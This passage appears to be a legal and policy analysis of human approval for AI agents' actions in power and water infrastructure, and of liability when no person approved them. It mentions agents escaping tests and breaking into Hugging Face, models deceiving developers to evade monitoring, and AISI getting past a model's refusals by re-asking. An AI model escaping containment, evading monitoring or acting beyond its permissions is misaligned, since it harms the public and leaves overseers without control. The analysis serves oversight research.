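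Where equipment needs protection within milliseconds, relays and safety instrumented systems can usually provide it without an AI agent. If an agent proposes to stop pumps or open breakers when those systems detect no danger, a person should normally decide. Otherwise, an intruder could cause an outage just by being detected, because the agent would shut the equipment down in response. An exception might be reasonable for an unstaffed site where engineers have tested the shutdown and confirmed that it is safe in every state of the plant.

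The Iberian blackout also shows how automatic protection can make a failure worse. Generators disconnected to protect themselves from high voltage, and each disconnection raised the voltage for the others. ENTSO-E's panel found that many protection settings departed from the requirements or did not suit the grid. Power Magazine reports that some generators tripped without the short delay that would have let a brief voltage spike pass.

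Defensive agents could repeat this pattern if many utilities bought the same product and it reacted to the same false alarm at each of them. Yazdinejad and colleagues want operators to notify neighbouring operators of automatic actions and share standards for what their systems may do. Notification would come too late in a collapse that takes seconds, so grid operators would also need to agree beforehand on how much equipment such agents may disconnect in total.

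## What the law requires of operators and AI developers

No law in force in the European Union or the United States appears to require a person to approve each physical action that an AI system takes in critical infrastructure. A US nuclear regulation that long predates AI agents comes closest. Other laws require operators to have people who can oversee an AI system or to secure their networks. Bills before Congress, such as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would mostly bind AI developers.

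| Rule | Whom it binds | Approval of each action? | How authorities check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties (from December 2027) | Providers and users of the AI system | No | Mostly the provider's own assessment |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Medium and large operators | No | Inspections, incident reports |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Operators whose infrastructure an AI system controls | No | The operator writes its own policy |
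| NERC standards | Companies that run the high-voltage grid | No, but certified people staff the control rooms | Regular audits, fines |
| US reactor licences | Nuclear plant operators | For some equipment | Inspectors at the plant |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Developers of the largest models | No | Yearly audits |

### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act attaches its heaviest duties to a list of high-risk uses, including the use of AI as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

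It is doubtful whether an agent that sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks counts as a safety component under the 2024 text. The text defines a safety component as a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property, and the agent seems to fit that definition. But a recital, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, describes these components as protecting infrastructure or people without being necessary for the system to function, and gives examples such as monitoring water pressure. A waterworks can't function properly without dosing chlorine. The recital also excludes components that serve only cybersecurity. A cybersecurity agent that cuts the data link to a pumping station might therefore be exempt from the high-risk duties, even though it can leave operators unable to control the pumps.

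For systems that do count, Article 14 requires the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context of use.

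These requirements do not oblige a human to approve each action in advance. An agent that changes the chlorine set point by itself could comply if a trained operator watches it and can press a stop button. Baum and Laux call an operator in this role "on the loop".

Article 14(5) goes further, but only for AI systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The user may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, and the Act requires the system's log to record who they were. National or EU law can waive the double check for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. The EU's legislators did not require a human check before each decision for AI systems in infrastructure.

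Police can usually wait a few minutes to confirm a possible biometric match, whereas a control loop cannot wait for approval. This is a fair reason to leave out relays and routine adjustments, but not rare and serious commands such as opening a dam's floodgates. A legislature could require approval for those commands by adapting Article 14(5), replacing the biometric match with a list of commands.

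The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. The duties for listed uses, including infrastructure, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as lifts, start on 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Because OT stays in service so long, an operator that installs an AI system in 2027 could run it for many years without these duties, although frequent updates might end the exemption.

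Once the duties start, providers of infrastructure systems will assess their own compliance, with no outside body involved. Authorities can demand the documents afterwards and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Providers must also report a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it, though an hour-long blackout may not qualify.

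Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that the Act is poorly suited to agents. It relies on a system's "intended purpose", but an agent works out its own steps towards a goal, and the developer cannot foresee them. They also object to the Act's separation of providers from the companies that use a system. If a utility builds an agent around an open-weight model and connects it to live equipment, they believe the Act gives no clear way to decide who is responsible for what the agent does.

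That second criticism seems too strong. Under Article 25, a company that repurposes a general-purpose AI system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties, so the utility would have to carry out the assessment itself. This could still be hard in practice, because the utility may know little about how the model works, and the Act exempts the providers of many open-source models from the duty to give such information to companies that build on them.

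Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties to evaluate and reduce "systemic" risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. These duties concern the model's dangers in general, so a developer can meet them without knowing whether any utility requires a person's approval before the model operates a breaker.

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

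Montana's Act, which the governor signed in April 2025, mainly limits the government's power to restrict people's lawful use of their own computing resources. Any such restriction must be necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. But the Act also has a section on critical infrastructure that an AI system controls in whole or in part.

In the bill as introduced, that section would have required the operator to be able to disable the AI system's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. That duty does not seem to be in the enacted law. The enacted section requires the operator to have a reasonable risk management policy that takes into account a recognised framework, such as NIST's for AI. The operator can write the policy after it has started using the system, and a plan it has prepared under federal requirements is enough. Some accounts of the Act still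 describe a mandatory shutdown mechanism, which matches the bill as introduced more closely than the enacted text.

Even the original duty was weaker than a requirement for prior approval. An operator who can take back control within, say, ten minutes can stop an agent from opening more breakers, but has not approved the ones it already opened. The duty would still have given staff a fallback if the agent or the approval gate failed.

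The rest of the Act could affect any rule Montana later adopts to require human approval of an agent's actions. A rule covering a short list of dangerous commands would probably pass the "narrowly tailored" test more easily than one covering everything an agent does.

### Rules for particular sectors

NERC's standards require grid companies to staff certain control-room posts with NERC-certified system operators. They define a system operator as an individual, so an AI agent cannot hold one of these posts. The standards do not require the certified operator to approve every command that software sends, and automatic generation control already sends commands every few seconds.

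Two of the standards come closer to requiring approval. One covers spoken instructions between people. When a control centre tells someone by phone to open a breaker, the recipient repeats the instruction back and the caller confirms it. A utility that replaces these calls with an agent sending commands electronically would lose this check, and with it a second person who might have noticed a mistake. The other standard requires companies to authorise and document changes to the software on their more important control systems. A person therefore has to approve new firmware for a relay, but an agent with the right account could open the breaker without approval.

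Enforcement of the standards is fairly strong for this field. Auditors visit the main grid operators at least every three years, and fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. But the standards would generally not cover the hypothetical fleet of home batteries.

The nuclear rule is stricter. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard licence conditions for power reactors, only a licensed operator or a supervised trainee may manipulate the controls. Other equipment that could affect the reactor's power may be operated only with the "knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator at the controls. This is close to requiring human approval for a defined class of actions. The rule was written with human technicians in mind, and it is unclear whether one consent could cover a series of adjustments by an AI agent. It works partly because there are few reactors, each with trained staff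 on every shift and inspectors based at the site.

NIS2 covers energy, transport, water and other sectors, generally where an operator has at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover. Many small waterworks fall below these thresholds. Operators must manage the risks to their networks through measures that include access control, backups and supplier security. Management must approve and oversee these measures, but NIS2 does not require a person to approve each action a system takes. An operator could therefore comply while giving an AI agent standing approval for a wide range of actions, if the surrounding security was good.

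American water utilities have no comparable national standard. After the attacks in the summer of 2026, two Senate Democrats introduced a bill to set cybersecurity standards for the utilities, an idea that Republicans and the industry have long fought (Willson, 2026, *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*). Another bill would bring more AI into infrastructure through a $100 million pilot programme that would give operators free access to frontier models for defence (Starks, 2026, *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*). If it passes, the programme's conditions would be a convenient place to require an approval gate.

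### What Congress has proposed for developers

The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the House in July 2026, closely follows California's SB 53. It uses the same casualty and damage thresholds, and the catastrophic incidents it describes include a cyberattack that a model conducts with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention". The bill's definitions do not mention critical infrastructure.

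The bill departs from California's wording by also counting help that a model gives in developing a "cyber weapon", if that help is not publicly available. An attack on a power grid could therefore qualify even if a person chose the target and approved every step, as long as the damage was large enough.

The proposals differ more over loss of control, as shown by a comparison with Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of recommendations to governments published in June 2026.

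| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending |
| Training compute | Frontier models only | More than 10^25 operations |
| Loss of control to report | Any | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
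| Outside check | Yearly audit, plus licensed verifiers for the very largest | At least one independent evaluator |

The House bill would probably have required the break-in at Hugging Face to be reported as a loss of control, although its definitions section does not define that term. Because nobody was hurt, the incident would count under Anthropic's wording only if it fitted another heading, such as deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring.

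Like SB 53, neither would do much about a utility's agent that makes a fatal mistake while following its instructions.

The second part of Anthropic's framework, on society's defences, recommends paying engineers to help infrastructure operators that cannot defend themselves, such as water utilities and rural electricity cooperatives. It also recommends reducing their equipment's exposure to the internet with data diodes, which let data out of a plant but not in. For a plant that only needs to export data, a diode is a stronger protection than an approval gate because it blocks any command an outside agent sends through that connection, approved or not. The framework also proposes a national reserve of protective relays and PLCs, which would help if an attack destroyed controllers the way Forescout's experiment destroyed one. It does not discuss human approval of individual actions.

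In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk above the same casualty or damage thresholds. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

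Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the House bill and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic then said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). For infrastructure, the main difficulty is the word "imminent". A model that could one day help someone attack a grid may pose no imminent risk when it is released, because no attacker has used it yet.

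A bipartisan Senate draft looked more promising for a few weeks. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune might introduce it within days, though its text was not public. The draft would create a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). The government could block unsafe models, developers could challenge those decisions in federal court, and states could no longer enforce their own laws on some of the same risks. The senators also considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026).

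The talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). He had described the draft as addressing "biological or nuclear threats", so it may never have been meant to cover an attack on a waterworks.

In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) listed three serious bills, not including the Senate draft. It described one of them, a revised FRONTIER Act, as the least prescriptive. The MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain a licence before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight" of AI development, but not of what an agent does at a utility.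 Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

Other bills address single parts of the problem. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Rep. Lieu's office, would require the largest developers to be able to shut their systems down and to keep records of failures. A shutdown could stop a runaway agent on a developer's own servers, but it could also interrupt an agent that is restoring power, so utilities would need to plan for that possibility. A 2026 bill from Sen. Warner's office on testing before release mentions critical infrastructure and uses the U.S. Code definition.

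### Proving that an approval was real

If a legislature required approval of each listed command, an inspector could check most of the paperwork by having a computer compare the gate's log with the devices' own records.

The AI Act requires companies that use high-risk systems to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. An intrusion or a slow drift in an agent's behaviour could take longer than that to discover, so it would be safer to keep approval records, which take up little space, for a year or two.

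Whether the approver thought about the request is much harder to establish. Timestamps help in extreme cases, such as 40 approvals in two minutes. The best evidence would come from planted dangerous requests. If an operator refuses each one independently with probability *r*, the chance of refusing *n* in a row is

*r*ⁿ

The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. An operator with the same refusal rate would pass two tests in a row less than 2% of the time, so a regulator could identify very careless approval quickly. Telling a good operator from a mediocre one takes longer. An operator who refuses 80% of dangerous commands would pass 13 tests in a row 5.5% of the time and 14 in a row 4.4%. At one test a fortnight, 14 tests take more than six months.

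A utility that writes its own tests has a reason to make them easy. The regulator could write the test requests instead, but it would need to know the plant well enough to make them plausible. The operators must also not learn to tell them from real requests.

Staff often know long before an inspector does that approvals have become a formality. Anthropic's framework would protect employees and contractors of AI developers who report problems, and would penalise false statements about compliance. A rule for utilities would need to protect control-room operators in the same way.

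### Inspecting a working plant

The natural way to test a gate is to send a command without approval and see whether the gate stops it. This is risky at a working substation, because if the gate fails, the breaker opens and customers may lose power.

Inspectors could test a spare controller with the same software, but it will not have every connection the real one has, such as a supplier's forgotten modem. They could also wait for a planned outage, but that may be months away. A reasonable compromise is to test the gate's logic on the spare controller and then search the live site for other routes to the devices.

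It makes more sense to certify the gate than the agent. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent has no fixed version to test. A gate can be ordinary software that rarely changes, and an inspector can record its version and check it again at the next visit.

The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems. A two-day inspection of each one every five years would take 20,000 working days a year, or about 100 full-time inspectors who understand both water treatment and AI agents. Fewer inspectors would be needed if the rule covered only systems that let an agent control equipment, probably a small share today, but the regulator would then depend on utilities to declare their agents.

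The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposed federal evaluation of AI models before release. The evaluator could not block a release, and a developer could release its model if the evaluation was not finished by the deadline. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on the agency's staff and tools. An approval rule for utilities should have no such deadline, so that an AI agent stays disconnected from the equipment until the mechanism for human approval of its actions has been tested.

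### Contractors and foreign suppliers

Many utilities would not build an agent themselves. A contractor might run it from another country on a model that a third company hosts, and any of these parties could change part of the system overnight. According to Osmond and Jego, an agent's real autonomy depends on its standing instructions, its access rights, its isolation from other systems and the code that links its steps. The utility may control only some of these.

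Existing law regulates suppliers partly through operators. NIS2 requires operators to consider the security of their direct suppliers, and NERC requires a supply-chain risk plan for the more important systems. The AI Act also applies directly to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, and foreign providers of high-risk systems must appoint a representative there. But if a small foreign company ignores the law, it may have few assets that a regulator can seize.

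The simplest solution is to make the utility responsible for the gate, no matter who supplies the agent. The utility should own the gate and its keys, and appoint the approvers. Otherwise a contractor's employee could remotely approve the actions of the contractor's own agent, without seeing the plant and with an incentive to keep the job moving. The utility's contract should also require the contractor to give notice before a model changes and to give inspectors access to its logs.

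### Several regulators for one mistake

If an AI agent at a European electricity company opens the wrong breakers and cuts off a city's power, NIS2 requires the company to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. If the company is a critical entity, the resilience directive requires a separate notification within 24 hours. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, the agent's provider may also have to report the incident within two days. The reports can go to three authorities, and in the first hours the same few engineers have to write them while they restore power.

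In the United States, the larger danger is that nobody receives a report. NERC's rule on reporting cyber incidents covers malicious or suspicious events, not mistakes by a company's own agent. Other NERC rules cover large losses of supply, but a mistake that causes a smaller loss, or one that another line makes up for, could go unreported. State laws on frontier models bind the developer, who may never hear of the mistake.

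Congress passed a law on cyber incident reporting for critical infrastructure in 2022, but four years later, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, there was still no settled definition of an incident that operators must report. A reporting rule based on a list of commands would be easier to apply. If an agent carried out a listed command without a valid approval, the operator would report it to its existing sector regulator, whatever the command's consequences, and that regulator would pass the report on.

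### Models that no provider supervises

Duties on developers work best while the developer still controls the model and can monitor its use, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw it. A developer can no longer do any of this after publishing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone can then run a copy on their own computer.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI compared two open-weight models from Chinese companies, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. They performed about as well as frontier models released four to seven months before them, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. On the simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a weaker Claude model. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence than those from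 its 70 shorter tasks because they come from a small number of cyber ranges.

Safeguards hardly slowed the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times. A long run on the range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, although DeepSeek would be less capable on each attempt.

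A model first completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system by May 2026. If open-weight models remained four to seven months behind closed ones, one would match it between September and December 2026. AISI warns against such projections because the closed models of April 2026 made an unusually large jump, which open models may take longer to repeat. Even so, a law that takes effect 18 months after it passes could do so well after the capability it is meant to control is freely available.

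A power to block releases can still delay a dangerous open-weight model if the developer is within the law's reach. The House bill covers developers in "interstate or foreign commerce", which in principle includes a Chinese company that offers its model to Americans, though enforcing an order against that company would be harder. Size thresholds leave another gap. Anthropic concedes in its framework that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall, in which case a developer could produce one while staying below the thresholds.

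Regulating developers, then, mostly delays attacks, and utilities have to use that time to change default passwords and take controllers off the public internet. Open weights are less of a problem for a utility's own agent and can make inspection easier. The utility can run the model on its own machines without sending plant data elsewhere, and no supplier can alter or withdraw it. An approval gate outside the model works the same way whether the weights are open or closed.

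## Who is liable when no person approved the action

Inspections and reporting duties apply whether or not anything has gone wrong. After an AI agent blacks out a city or contaminates its water, prosecutors ask whether anyone committed a crime, and victims ask who will compensate them. Nobody can prosecute or sue the agent, so liability has to fall on a person or company, even if no person approved what the agent did.

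### The American hacking law

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which appears in the U.S. Code's *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*. Section 1030(a)(5) contains three offences that concern damage. Roughly, a person commits them by:

- (A) knowingly sending a program or command and so intentionally causing damage without permission
- (B) intentionally accessing a protected computer without permission and so recklessly causing damage
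- (C) intentionally accessing a protected computer without permission and so causing damage and loss, even by accident

Protected computers include those connected to the internet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime* (2014). Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. This definition was written for computers and fits physical harm awkwardly. If an intruder's agent opens a breaker with an ordinary command, the controller still works as designed. A prosecutor would have to argue that the agent had altered the controller's data or made the power system unavailable. That argument would probably succeed, but the damage is less obvious than when an intruder wipes a hard disk. An injury, or a threat to public health or safety, can raise the maximum sentence.

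The table applies the elements to three defendants. The mental element is the intention, knowledge or recklessness that a crime requires.

| Element | Attacker who gave an agent a broad goal | Developer whose test escaped | Operator whose agent damaged its own plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Yes, through the agent | Yes, through the agent | Yes |
| Permission | None | None from the victim | Yes, the operator's own |
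| Damage | Yes | Depends on what the agent changed | Yes |
| Mental element | Usually intention | Perhaps recklessness about damage, but no intention to access | Carelessness at most |

### An attacker who names only the goal

Suppose an intruder tells an AI agent to cause a blackout and leaves it to run unsupervised. According to *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Alston & Bird, courts are likely to treat the agent as a tool, because the intruder supplied the intention by setting the objective. It should not matter that the intruder never learned which breakers the agent chose. No grid company would agree to a blackout, so an instruction to cause one is also an instruction to access the company's systems without permission.

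Liability is harder to decide when the goal is vaguer. Suppose a trader who will profit if electricity prices rise tells an agent to make the investment pay, and the agent opens breakers. Alston & Bird expect courts to ask whether the intrusion was a foreseeable result of the instruction. Courts might also apply the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats people as knowing a fact if they deliberately avoided confirming it. A trader who picked an agent known for hacking and switched off its logs would risk conviction, while one who used an ordinary office assistant probably would not be guilty. Foreseeability alone is a poor substitute for knowledge, since people often fail to foresee what they should have.

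The best precedent is *United States v. Morris*. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He wanted to expose weak security without doing harm, but he underestimated how often the program would reinfect the same machine. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or became unusable.

Morris argued on appeal that prosecutors had to prove he intended the damage. In 1991 the court ruled that the law, as then worded, required intent to gain access but not intent to cause damage. Morris also argued that he had permission to use some computers on the network and had merely exceeded it. The court rejected this too, partly because he had exploited a mail program in a way unrelated to its purpose and his program had guessed passwords to enter other machines.

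Morris was convicted even though he did not approve each infection, so the case weighs against an attacker who leaves an agent running. A record of him approving each infection would have made the prosecution easier.

### A developer whose test escaped

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) applies the CFAA to the agents that broke out of tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. It suggests that a developer could be reckless if it told a highly capable model to exploit software, disabled its safeguards and left it some connection to the internet. The developer would then risk prosecution under clause (B), and victims could sue under another part of the Act.

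That argument covers only half of the clause. The clause requires only recklessness about the damage, but the defendant must have "intentionally" accessed the computer without permission. OpenAI's researchers wanted their models to break into test systems, not into Hugging Face. Morris wanted his program to enter other people's computers and was surprised only by the harm, whereas in the escaped tests the entry itself was unexpected.

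American courts normally attribute crimes to a company through the conduct and intentions of its employees and other human agents. A model is not one of them, so a prosecutor could not easily reply that the models chose to enter and that the company is responsible for them. Arguing wilful blindness does not help the prosecutor much either if the developer tried to contain the model, even if it did so badly.

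Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche*, a 2021 civil case in which the court found that a car owner had adequately alleged intent under the CFAA after a remote software update caused unintended damage. But Porsche meant to send the update, so the case seems more relevant to a supplier that installs a new model in a utility's control system without asking than to an AI action that no person approved.

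Courts may judge later escapes more harshly. Alston & Bird say that ignored warnings, disabled controls or excessive access rights could change the legal analysis. After the summer of 2026, a developer could hardly claim to be unaware of the danger. That awareness helps to prove recklessness, but it doesn't show that anyone intended the access. Intent would be shown if staff noticed an agent inside a stranger's system and let it continue.

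Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessment, their containment measures and the names of those who approved a test, because this record can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. The same record could also help the prosecution if it describes the escape that later happened and gives no good reason for going ahead, because it then shows that the company knew the risk.

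### An operator whose own agent did the damage

A CFAA case against the third defendant fails because a waterworks has permission to run software on its own controllers. If its agent adds too much chlorine, nobody has accessed a computer without permission. An employee who used the agent for sabotage could be guilty under clause (A), but a careless employee would not be. Other crimes might apply. In England, for example, prosecutors could consider gross negligence manslaughter if people died.

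Permission is less clear when more than one party can grant or refuse it. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, customers had given a shopping agent access to their Amazon accounts, and Amazon told Perplexity, the agent's developer, to stop. Alston & Bird report that a court thought Amazon likely to succeed on some of its claims, because access could be unauthorised despite the customers' consent. An appeal is pending and the order against Perplexity is on hold. If the reasoning is upheld, a homeowner's consent might not protect the developer of an outside agent that keeps using a battery company's control system after the company has told the developer to stop.

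The court focused on the withdrawn permission, not on whether a person had directed each visit. This is a reason to expect that approval of individual actions will matter little in deciding whether access was lawful.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and other criminal statutes in which someone used AI to break into or damage a computer. The priority also covers using agents to obtain data unlawfully for a later crime.

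The president's order makes prosecution more likely where the law already applied. Alston & Bird note that it neither expands the CFAA nor creates new grounds for a lawsuit, and a president cannot rewrite a statute. Cohen and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the change when they write that companies may now face criminal and civil exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. The order addresses people who use AI to break into systems, so it gives little guidance on agents that do so against their users' wishes.

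### The British offence

Britain has a computer crime that fits infrastructure better. Section 3ZA of the Computer Misuse Act, which Parliament added in 2015, applies if someone:

- does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, or causes one
- knows that the act is unauthorised
- causes serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security, or a significant risk of it
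- intends that damage or is reckless about it

Damage to human welfare includes disruption to supplies of water, energy or fuel. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life in the most serious cases.

An attacker who launched an agent would clearly "cause" its acts. A significant risk of serious damage is enough for the offence, so it could cover an agent that opened a city's main breakers even if a backup line carried the load. Prosecutors would not have to argue about whether a controller that still worked had been damaged.

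The other two defendants would probably escape liability again. The developer did not know that its agent was acting without permission, and the operator is entitled to decide what happens on its own computers. Like the CFAA, section 3ZA contains no test for whether anyone approved the individual action.

### Civil claims after an agent's mistake

Civil law addresses the question of approval more directly because it can hold a company responsible for carelessness. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges, lawyers and academics, published a legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues). It covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. Courts do not have to follow the statement, but they are likely to take it seriously.

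The taskforce's main conclusion is that existing English law is mostly adequate. Contracts will settle many disputes between companies, and negligence law will cover most of the rest. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Liability depends in large part on how autonomous the system was and how far people supervised it, or should have.

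Because of the words "of the kind", it should be enough for a claimant to show that an engineer could have foreseen overdosing. The claimant would not have to show that the waterworks foresaw an agent making 16 small chlorine increases in a row.

Liability also depends on a company's place in the supply chain. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the developer of a narrow application is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. The developer of a general-purpose model is usually not liable for uses it could not foresee. A company that sells an agent for dosing chlorine is therefore more likely to be liable than the company whose language model the agent runs on. If an intruder misuses the model, its developer is unlikely to be liable unless the model was obviously dangerous or the developer failed to prevent misuse that it could and should have stopped.

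An employer must provide a safe system of work and cannot pass that duty to anyone else. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that an employer is likely to be liable if an AI system causes the harm this duty is meant to prevent, even if using the system was not negligent. If a utility's AI agent re-energises a line and injures the utility's own repair crew, the crew would therefore have a strong claim whether or not a person approved the action.

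Customers in a blackout are worse off. In *Spartan Steel*, an English case from the early 1970s, workmen cut a factory's power cable. The factory recovered its losses on the metal in the furnace, but not the profit on later batches it could not start. An agent's mistake that cuts power to a city for an hour could thus cost businesses a great deal while the utility owes them little. Some American rules limit recovery further. New York's highest court held in 1985 that a tenant who fell on dark stairs during the 1977 blackout could not sue the power company, because the landlord, not the tenant, was the company's customer for that lighting.

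Britain's strict product liability rules do not require proof of carelessness, but they apply to physical goods. According to Whittaker, they would cover AI built into a machine but are unlikely to cover pure software. A dosing pump sold with an agent inside might be covered, while the same agent downloaded onto the plant's server probably would not. The Law Commission plans to review this question.

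### Whether a missing approval is negligent

No general rule makes it negligent to let software act without approval, since such a rule would make every protective relay a breach. A court would ask what a careful operator would have done about this kind of action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that a person should approve an agent's high-impact actions. This advice is voluntary, but a claimant would cite it. *Acting with AI (2026)* lists authorisation and deviation from the assigned task among the factors that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, already takes into account. An approval record is direct evidence of whether an action was authorised and whether it deviated from the task.

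American courts sometimes use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. This is almost the same as the earlier calculation of when a review is worth its cost, where a $20 review was worthwhile if a wrong command would do more than $20,000 of harm. By those numbers, skipping the review looks negligent for a breaker operation that could cause $1 million of harm, but reasonable for a command that could cause only $5,000. A utility could also argue that tested limits protect people better than a tired approver.

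The claimant then has to prove that the missing approval made a difference, which in civil cases normally means showing that it more likely than not did. Few of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment refused the dangerous command. If a utility's approvers were no more likely to refuse, the utility could argue that they would probably have approved the fatal command anyway.

It would be perverse to reward a utility for having careless approvers, so a court would probably ask what a competent approver would have done, and the claimant would win if the error was plain. If the error was hard to see, the claimant might do better to argue that the utility should have had an automated check. Such a check did far better in the same experiment, so its absence would be a more convincing cause of the harm than the absence of human approval.

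The taskforce also discusses harm with several causes, such as a bad sensor, a poorly designed agent and a missing approval. Mishcon de Reya report that in limited circumstances a claimant may have to prove only that each company's breach materially contributed to the damage.

### Whether a recorded approval shifts the blame

An approval links one person by name to a decision the agent prepared. For example, a night-shift operator at a waterworks could face a claim over a chemical overdose.

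| What happened | Does the utility pay? | Is the operator at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent raised the dose without approval | Yes, if a careful utility would have required approval or set limits | No |
| The operator approved a dose that was plainly too high | Yes | Yes |
| The operator approved a dose that looked right because of a faulty sensor | Yes, if the utility maintained the sensor or designed the screen badly | Probably not |

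In the second case the utility pays because English law makes employers answer for wrongs that employees commit at work. Whittaker explains that this rule covers an employee's wrongful use of AI but not the AI system itself, which is not a legal person. A recorded approval therefore does not spare the utility from paying, and it could make the claim easier because the victim can point to a careless human.

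The employer may still dismiss the operator, or a regulator may withdraw their licence. The think tank interface draws a comparison with UK vehicle law, which it says protects the user of an automated vehicle who has no effective control over it. A similar principle would suit an approver who had two minutes to decide, a misleading screen and no real freedom to refuse. To make such a defence possible, the gate's log should include what the screen showed, how long the operator had and how many other requests were waiting.

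Approvals may shift blame from one company to another. If an agent's supplier told the utility to approve every breaker operation and the utility turned the approvals off, the utility might recover less from the supplier. Pinsent Masons report that the taskforce lists ignoring instructions and failing to intervene as possible grounds for reducing damages. If a person approved the command, the supplier could argue that the person caused the harm. Suppliers therefore have a reason to sell agents that ask for approval often, even when nobody has time to consider the requests.

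### Whether existing law is enough

Scholars disagree about how well the law handles AI agents. Herbosch (2025) argues in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that today's agents are more like traditional products than people commonly assume. This supports the taskforce's view that courts can adapt existing rules.

Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for changes that would make AI companies liable for catastrophic risks and their systems' conduct. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees gaps in liability, especially for model developers. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises the more basic problem that negligence may be the wrong framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care could owe nothing to the people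 harmed when its AI system escapes.

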